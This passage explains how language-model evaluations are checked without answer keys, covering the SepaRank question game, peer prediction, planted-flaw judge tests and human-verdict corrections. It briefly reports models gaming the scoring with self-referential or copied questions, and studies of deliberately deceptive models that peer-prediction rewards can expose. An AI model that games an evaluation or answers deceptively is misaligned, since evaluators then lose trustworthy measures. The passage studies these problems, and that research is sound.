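Most of the published examples are short factual questions, such as whether France shares a land border with Brazil (it does, through French Guiana) and whether "strawberry" contains exactly three r's.

Some questions have little to do with knowledge. One model repeatedly asked whether the current year was 2025 and committed to yes, but it also committed to yes when it asked whether the year was 2026. Kimi K2.7 identified the pattern and reported 1, predicting that the proposer would say yes instead of working out the date.

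A player called Judy asked whether the solver's own name was on a list of five names, so the true answer depended on the solver. If three solvers find their names on the list and two don't, and all five answer truthfully with certainty, Judy earns 0.96 for a question that requires no ability. GPT-5.5 inferred from earlier rounds that Judy had probably committed to the answer that was true for Judy.

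Another question asked whether exactly one of two statements was true. The first was "2 + 2 = 5", and the second was that Erin, the proposer, had committed to "no" as the answer to this question. If Erin committed to "no", the second statement is true and the right answer is "yes". If Erin committed to "yes", both statements are false and the right answer is "no". Whatever Erin commits to is wrong, so a solver can only guess. SepaRank's rules allow such questions.

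Models also copied questions from earlier rounds. According to *measuring intelligence beyond human*, the share of duplicates in the plain-language version rose from 3% in the first five rounds to 20% in the last five. The paper warns that weaker models can benefit from questions that stronger ones invented. A copied question should score poorly against attentive solvers, because the earlier committed answer is on record. It can still score well if solvers ignore the record or doubt that the new proposer will commit to the same answer.

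The experiment did not test essays, advice or plans, and its rules give no obvious way to include them. A proposer could ask whether one policy memo is better than another, but solvers would then have to guess the proposer's taste, and nobody would have to write a memo.

### Paying for reports that help predict other reports

Economists faced a similar problem before language models existed. They wanted to reward people for honest answers that nobody could check, such as reviews of a paper or reports of a drug's side effects. Lehmann surveys more than 25 methods for doing this.

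The simplest method is output agreement, which rewards people when their answers match. An early example was a game in which two players labelled the same picture and scored if their labels were the same. Lehmann points out that a player who recognises an Iberian lynx should write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the exact species. Similarly, a solver in SepaRank that knows more than the proposer should give the proposer's likely mistake as its answer.

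Peer prediction rewards something subtler. A person earns more if their report helps to predict what someone else will report. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt for language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the payment is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

where A_s is the answer of the model being scored, A_t is another model's answer, and a third model, the expert, supplies the probabilities. The payment is positive if seeing A_s made the expert give A_t a higher probability.

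Suppose two people review policy memos. Each honestly considers half of them sound, and their honest opinions match 80% of the time. The table gives each reviewer's average payment under the two methods, using natural logarithms:

| What the reviewers do | One point for matching | Peer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Both always write "sound" | 1.00 | 0 |

Reviewers earn more by ignoring the memos under output agreement, but they earn nothing by doing so under peer prediction, because a report that never changes doesn't help predict anything.

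### Uninformative equilibria

Peer prediction makes empty reports less profitable, but it gives a lone honest reviewer no reason to stay honest. If the other reviewer always writes "sound", nothing the first one writes can improve the prediction, so honest work also earns zero. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone's report ignores what they know and nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that such equilibria exist, with an expected payment of zero, for one well-known form of peer prediction. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proves that they also exist in markets that pay traders according to later traders' predictions.

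With output agreement, people may drift into such an equilibrium. In the model in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), each grader forms a detailed impression of an essay but can report only "high" or "low", so needs a cut-off. Suppose the usual cut-off moves slightly above the point where the two reports have the same expected score. A grader whose impression is exactly at the cut-off now expects the other grader's impression to be lower, and does better by reporting "low". That pushes the cut-off up again, and the process can continue until everyone reports "low" for every essay.

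SepaRank also has an uninformative equilibrium, in which every proposer always commits to yes and every solver always reports 1. The solvers lose nothing, which is their best possible result. A proposer that switched to no would still earn nothing, because the solvers' reports would not change. The models in the experiment stayed far from this outcome, and most of their commitments were honest. This may be because developers train models to answer truthfully and nobody had trained these models to win at SepaRank.

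Experiments with people give peer prediction limited support. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a study in which online workers were truthful more often when paid a fixed amount than when paid by peer prediction. The task took little effort, though, and the workers were told only the payments, with no suggestion that honesty was a good strategy. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend these methods yet, partly because most of them are too complicated for participants to understand.

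A simpler method did better. Lehmann reports that in a trial with 1,284 people, participants forecast more accurately when they were paid for predicting an expert group's forecasts than when nobody rewarded accuracy. The participants could reasonably assume that the experts were trying to be right. A solver in SepaRank has less reason to assume this about a proposer, because the proposer loses nothing directly by committing to a false answer.

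### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium in their method, and that no other equilibrium gives higher scores on average. The proof assumes that the models start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove a weaker result for models with different beliefs, in which honesty is approximately an equilibrium if the pool of models is large and varied enough. Neither result rules out uninformative equilibria.

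Qiu and colleagues ran experiments using models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters and questions from 85 subject areas. Ordinary model judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still distinguished honest models from deceptive ones when the expert was more than 100 times smaller than the models it scored. In another experiment, they used peer-prediction rewards to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. It regained most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters.

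These results are more promising than those with people, perhaps because training can teach a model to respond to a reward it could not explain. But this theory defines an honest answer as whatever the model believes, so peer prediction can reward models that share a false belief, because their answers help predict each other.

Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can still score well, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with a common mistake, but less so for condolence letters, where a conventional letter is probably a better guide to what the other models will write than an unusually good one.

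## Checking the ratings against something outside the models

When every judge on a panel prefers policy memo A to policy memo B, we can't tell from their verdicts alone whether A is better or only more polished. An anchor is evidence from outside the rated models that can help answer this. For example, a tester could give the same judges a polished memo that misreads a statute and a plain memo that gets it right. If the judges prefer the polished one, their preference for A is weak evidence that A is better.

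A rating that passes such a test is no longer circular, because it no longer depends only on the models' own judgement. But the test has to be one that the judges could fail, and it supports the rating only for the kind of quality it checks. Testers have three main kinds of anchor:

| Anchor | What fixes the right verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with known answers | An answer key | Open questions have no key |
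| Pairs built so that one answer is worse | The way the tester made them | Covers only flaws that someone thought to plant |
| Human verdicts | People's judgement | They cost a lot, and people have biases too |

A few trusted comparisons can be enough to answer a narrow question, such as whether to correct for a judge's preference for longer answers. This correction helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Xu, Zeng and colleagues propose using it only if the corrected ranking agrees with a small set of trusted comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected one does. In 6,000 trials with five trusted comparisons, this rule allowed a harmful correction twice, and with ten or more it never did. But even with 40, it allowed a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

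### Questions with known answers

Margalit and colleagues checked the marks in Agents-as-Peers against answer keys, using 264 questions from TruthfulQA and 611 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The twelve models marked each other's answers as in the main contest. On TruthfulQA, accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with the marks from other models, much higher than its correlation with the marks models gave themselves. On GSM8K, the correlation with the marks from other models was 0.873.

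With only twelve models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.904 figure is roughly 0.69 to 0.97. This is still good evidence that the marks follow correctness when there is a correct answer, but much weaker evidence about open-ended work, partly because the judges may have seen these public tests in training, as Margalit and colleagues acknowledge. A judge that has memorized the answer can mark accurately without assessing the argument, which isn't possible for open-ended tasks such as writing a condolence letter to a particular family.

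Judging open-ended answers also takes skills that marking factual answers doesn't test, such as weighing clarity against rigour in two sound policy memos. The human check on Agents-as-Peers' own questions, where the correlation with the models' marks was 0.520, mostly concerned facts too. Of the 57 answers that the human marker scored below 7, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events. Only nine had unsupported claims or contradicted the premise of a creative task.

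Questions with known answers are therefore more useful for rejecting judges than for approving them. A tester can mix these questions in with the open-ended ones and drop any judge that grades them inaccurately.

### Pairs with a planted flaw

A tester who damages an answer on purpose knows which version is worse without asking anyone. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test judges on pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant. Both conversations in a pair draw on the same document, but in one of them the assistant makes a single planted mistake. The seven kinds of mistake include contradicting an earlier claim, inventing an answer that the document doesn't contain, and burying the main point in a muddled structure.

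GPT-5.5 writes the two conversations separately, because if one were a damaged copy of the other, a judge could find the flaw by looking for the only difference. Both conversations give the assistant the same opportunity to go wrong. If the flaw is an invented answer, for example, the user in each conversation asks something the document doesn't cover, and in the better one the assistant admits that it can't tell.

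A judge gets credit only if it identifies the better conversation, the turn with the mistake, and the kind of mistake, so it can't score well by guessing between two options.

Tang and colleagues removed nearly half of the pairs before publishing the test:

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 writes the pairs | 1,200 |
| GPT-5.5 rejects pairs that don't follow the plan or contain other errors | 821 |
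| Drop pairs on which all the judges were right or all were wrong | 703 |
| Drop pairs that people found mislabelled or ambiguous | 686 |
| Drop the hardest 5% | 652 |

Tang and colleagues read a random 120 of the 703 pairs and rejected 17, or 14%. If the unread pairs were flawed at the same rate, about 80 of them were bad, and the final step removed only 34 pairs. So perhaps 50 or more of the final 652 have a wrong or debatable label. The researchers dropped the hardest pairs because the problems were concentrated there.

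Pairs that every judge gets wrong can't help rank the judges, and Tang and colleagues suspect that many of them are mislabelled. But a blind spot shared by all the judges would also show up in these pairs, so a tester who wants to catch shared errors should have people read them before discarding them.

Among 21 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with an Elo rating of 1959, GPT-5.5 second with 1867 and gpt-oss-20b last with 762. Weak judges tended to label every mistake as evasion, and the weakest used that label about 42 percentage points too often. Ignoring the kind of mistake hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.968).

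Two judges ranked much higher on pairs they had written themselves. GPT-5.5 ranked second on its own pairs but seventh on those written by Claude Opus 4.7, and Opus 4.7 ranked third on its own pairs but eleventh on GPT-5.5's. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order. An anchor written by a model is therefore only partly independent of the models, and the writer should be neither a contestant nor a judge.

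Testers can plant flaws in a response to check whether a judge recognizes qualities that no answer key covers, such as clear structure. In a condolence letter, a tester could replace a personal memory with a cliché. But someone still has to decide that the change makes the letter worse. A judge that detects the cliché may also be unable to rank two good letters.

### Nonsense that still gets good marks

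Cruder damage should be easier to spot, but some judges miss it. In the test described by Šindelář and Bojar (2025) in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, three models read a text, a question and an answer, and marked the answer from 0 to 100. The organisers then altered the questions, answers or texts so that they no longer fitted together. The table shows the average marks:

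| Judge | Unaltered | Nonsensical or unrelated question | Answer to a different question | Scrambled answer or wrong text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.9 | 67.4 | 59.4 | 32.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 65.5 | 49.4 | 26.4 | 13.3 |

Šindelář and Bojar write that nonsensical questions lowered GPT-4.1-nano's average only from 65 to 49. In their table captions, those figures are for swapped answers, so the third and fourth columns may be reversed. Either way, most of the altered items deserved marks near zero, but only one of the nine averages was below 25.

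Some of the high marks were justified. One question about how bacteria produce insulin came with a text about a political party's election committee. A solver replied that the text didn't contain the answer, and Gemma rightly gave that reply 100. But Gemma also gave 95 to a solver that explained insulin production from general knowledge, though the task was to use only the text. Šindelář and Bojar think it unlikely that correct refusals explain the whole problem.

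Comparing the judges with each other would not have exposed this problem. Gemma and GPT-4.1-nano agreed on which third of the scale an answer belonged in for 82% of ordinary answers, and for 85% of answers to questions whose words had been shuffled. All three judges are small models, and stronger ones would probably do much better. The test is cheap enough to run on any panel of judges.

### Correcting model verdicts with a few human ones

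Human verdicts can correct a judge as well as test it. Suppose a judge compares memos by models A and B on 10,000 topics and prefers A's on 62% of them. People and the judge both compare memos on another 400 topics, chosen at random from the same source. People prefer A's memo on 214 of these topics (53.5%), the judge prefers it on 250 (62.5%), and the two disagree on 100.

The judge favours A by 9 points more than people do, so the corrected win rate is 62 − 9 = 53%. This removes the bias, but the result is no more precise than the 400 human verdicts alone, because the estimate of the bias is itself noisy. A better version relies on the judge only partly:

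$$\hat\theta = \bar h_n + \lambda(\bar j_N - \bar j_n)$$

Here h̄ₙ is A's win rate among the human verdicts, j̄ₙ is its win rate with the judge on the same topics, and j̄_N is its win rate with the judge on the large set. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the simple correction. The best value in this example is about 0.5:

| Evidence | A's win rate | 95% margin of error |
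|---|---|---|
| 10,000 judge verdicts | 62.0% | ±1.0 |
| 400 human verdicts | 53.5% | ±4.9 |
| Both, with λ = 1 | 53.0% | ±4.9 |
| Both, with λ = 0.5 | 53.3% | ±4.3 |

The judge's verdicts alone make A the clear winner, but the corrected interval runs from about 49% to 58%. Together, the 400 human verdicts and the 10,000 extra ones are as informative as about 530 human verdicts would be on their own.

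A judge that passes or fails single answers needs a slightly different correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses answers that people have also marked to estimate two rates: how often the judge passes good answers (q₁) and how often it fails bad ones (q₀). If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the true share of good ones is

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

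If a judge passes 90% of good memos, 30% of bad ones and 72% of a model's memos overall, then 70% of that model's memos are good. The judge's pass rates for good and bad memos can differ between models. If model B writes more persuasively and the judge passes 40% of its bad memos, the same 72% overall means that only 64% are good. Using another model's rates for model B could therefore give it a false lead of 6 points.

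*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends the correction to websites that rank many models and use earlier votes to choose which pairs to show people. In simulations, the method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that a site must keep assigning some human comparisons at random when the judge is imperfect.

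### Where people and judges differ

The corrections above estimate how far a judge's results differ from people's, but not why. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, model the difference directly:

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma \cdot X$$

Z_human is people's underlying score for an answer, and β scales it to the judge's score. X lists features such as length and bold text, and γ measures how much more each feature counts toward the judge's score than toward people's.

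They tested six judges, including GPT-4.1, on 2,780 human-graded answers and about 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. A version without the features, fitted to 20–320 human verdicts, predicted other human verdicts better than the judges' raw output did. It also beat a simpler statistical correction, mainly on the graded answers.

With the features included, people valued longer answers more than the judges did on both datasets, contrary to a common assumption. Penalising long answers would therefore have moved the judges' ratings further from people's. In the Chatbot Arena data, people also valued creativity more, and the judges valued bold text more. For technical questions the differences were not statistically significant, though that sample was smaller.

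All six judges differed from people in the same direction on length, creativity and bold text. If these judges had formed a panel, comparing them with each other could not have revealed these shared tastes, because they would have agreed. Finding them required human votes, which is the main reason to have an anchor.

This method makes stronger assumptions than the simple correction. If the list leaves out an important feature, the corrected scores can still be biased.

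### How many human verdicts a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can gain. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then each true verdict can become at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times as informative, however many verdicts the judge gives. They also show that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can at best halve the number of human verdicts needed.

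Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes ten mistakes. The judge's ratings are most useful if it rejects all ten wrong answers and, by mistake, ten correct ones. Even then, only half of the rejected answers are wrong, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the factor approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

The result rests on four premises, which hold to different degrees for open-ended tasks:

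| Premise | Does it hold for open-ended tasks? |
|---|---|
| Each verdict has two possible values, and a trusted source gives the true one | Yes for choices between two answers, if human verdicts count as true |
| The trusted verdicts cover a random sample of questions | Yes, if the tester samples that way |
| The correction leaves no bias on average | Yes for the simple correction |
| The judge agrees with the trusted verdicts no more often than the model succeeds | Often not |

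The last premise often fails because a model succeeds in a comparison by winning it. A leading model may win only 55% of its comparisons with close rivals, while *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68% of human preferences between chatbots' answers. The factor is then not guaranteed to stay below 2.

The formula with ρ still sets a limit, which can be stricter. If people and the judge each prefer either side half the time, 68% agreement means a correlation of about 0.37 and a factor of only 1.16. Agreement of 80% gives a factor of 1.56. Saving more than half of the human verdicts takes a factor above 2, which requires agreement above about 85%. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), a 2023 study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. A judge might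 therefore have to predict one person's choice better than another person could to save that many verdicts.

Dorner and colleagues' experiments fit this. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 for all six models, though it came close for some. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge report probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat.

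Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, as it may be when a judge only has to confirm one specific error in a proof. A person who writes clumsy condolence letters may still recognise a good one, but it is not known whether models can judge such letters better than they can write them.

### Are people a good enough standard?

Human verdicts share many of the faults of the model ratings they are supposed to correct. People also respond to style, and they often disagree with each other. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on business decisions, calls human evaluation the best method for open-ended tasks but accepts that other evaluators would give different numbers. Repeating the test on newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable.

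Disagreement between people is the less serious problem, because more verdicts will cancel out their errors if those errors are mostly independent. When people judge a condolence letter, some of their disagreement is a real difference in taste, which a rating of average preferences can include.

Bias toward a style is a more serious problem because a larger sample doesn't remove a bias that raters share. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers. If voters on a website prefer confident memos and experts prefer accurate ones, the tester needs expert verdicts to correct the votes, as with a model judge's ratings.

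An anchor can be imperfect as long as it makes different mistakes from the judges it checks, and Maia Polo and colleagues' results suggest that people often do. When people and models share a weakness, such as trusting a persuasive but false argument, human votes wouldn't reveal it. A pair of answers with a planted false claim would be a better test, because the right verdict doesn't depend on anyone's impression.

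### Why a high correlation says little about the leaders

Most checks of a ranking end in a single correlation, and that figure depends heavily on how different the models are. Suppose a panel's ratings equal the models' true quality plus random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The same panel then looks excellent or poor depending on the group:

| Group | Standard deviation of true quality | Expected correlation |
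|---|---|---|
| All models | 10 | 0.96 |
| The stronger half | 4 | 0.80 |
| The top few | 1 | 0.32 |

Rank correlations can hide mistakes at the top in the same way. In a field of 20 models, reversing the order of the top four still leaves a correlation of 0.985. In RankJudge, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 moved a lot when the writer changed, but the correlation across all 21 judges would still have been 0.94 if the other 19 had kept the same order. SepaRank's correlation of 0.94 with other tests also came from a wide range of models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.5.

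Judges may also make coarser distinctions than their marks suggest. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 marked answers from 1 to 10 but reliably separated only three levels, roughly 1–2, 3–5 and 6–10. Such a judge could help spot bad answers, but most answers from leading models would fall in the top group, where the judge could not reliably tell them apart.

A judge weaker than the models it rates can reverse their order. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Model A gets those 80 questions right and 10 of the others, while model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the others. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, it marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so A scores 90 and B scores 85, although B is better. Dorner and colleagues also show that, without further assumptions, a judge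 that agrees with the truth 85% of the time guarantees the right order only for models more than 30 points apart.

People's votes may not separate the leaders either. Sargent and colleagues cite Arena's mathematics ranking from October 2026, in which the top model's true place could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th. If one model's true win rate against another is 52%, a tester needs about 2,400 human verdicts to put the measured rate 1.96 standard errors above 50%. A judge at the limit of 2 would reduce the number of human verdicts needed to about 1,200, and one with GPT-5.2's level of agreement would reduce it only to about 2,100.
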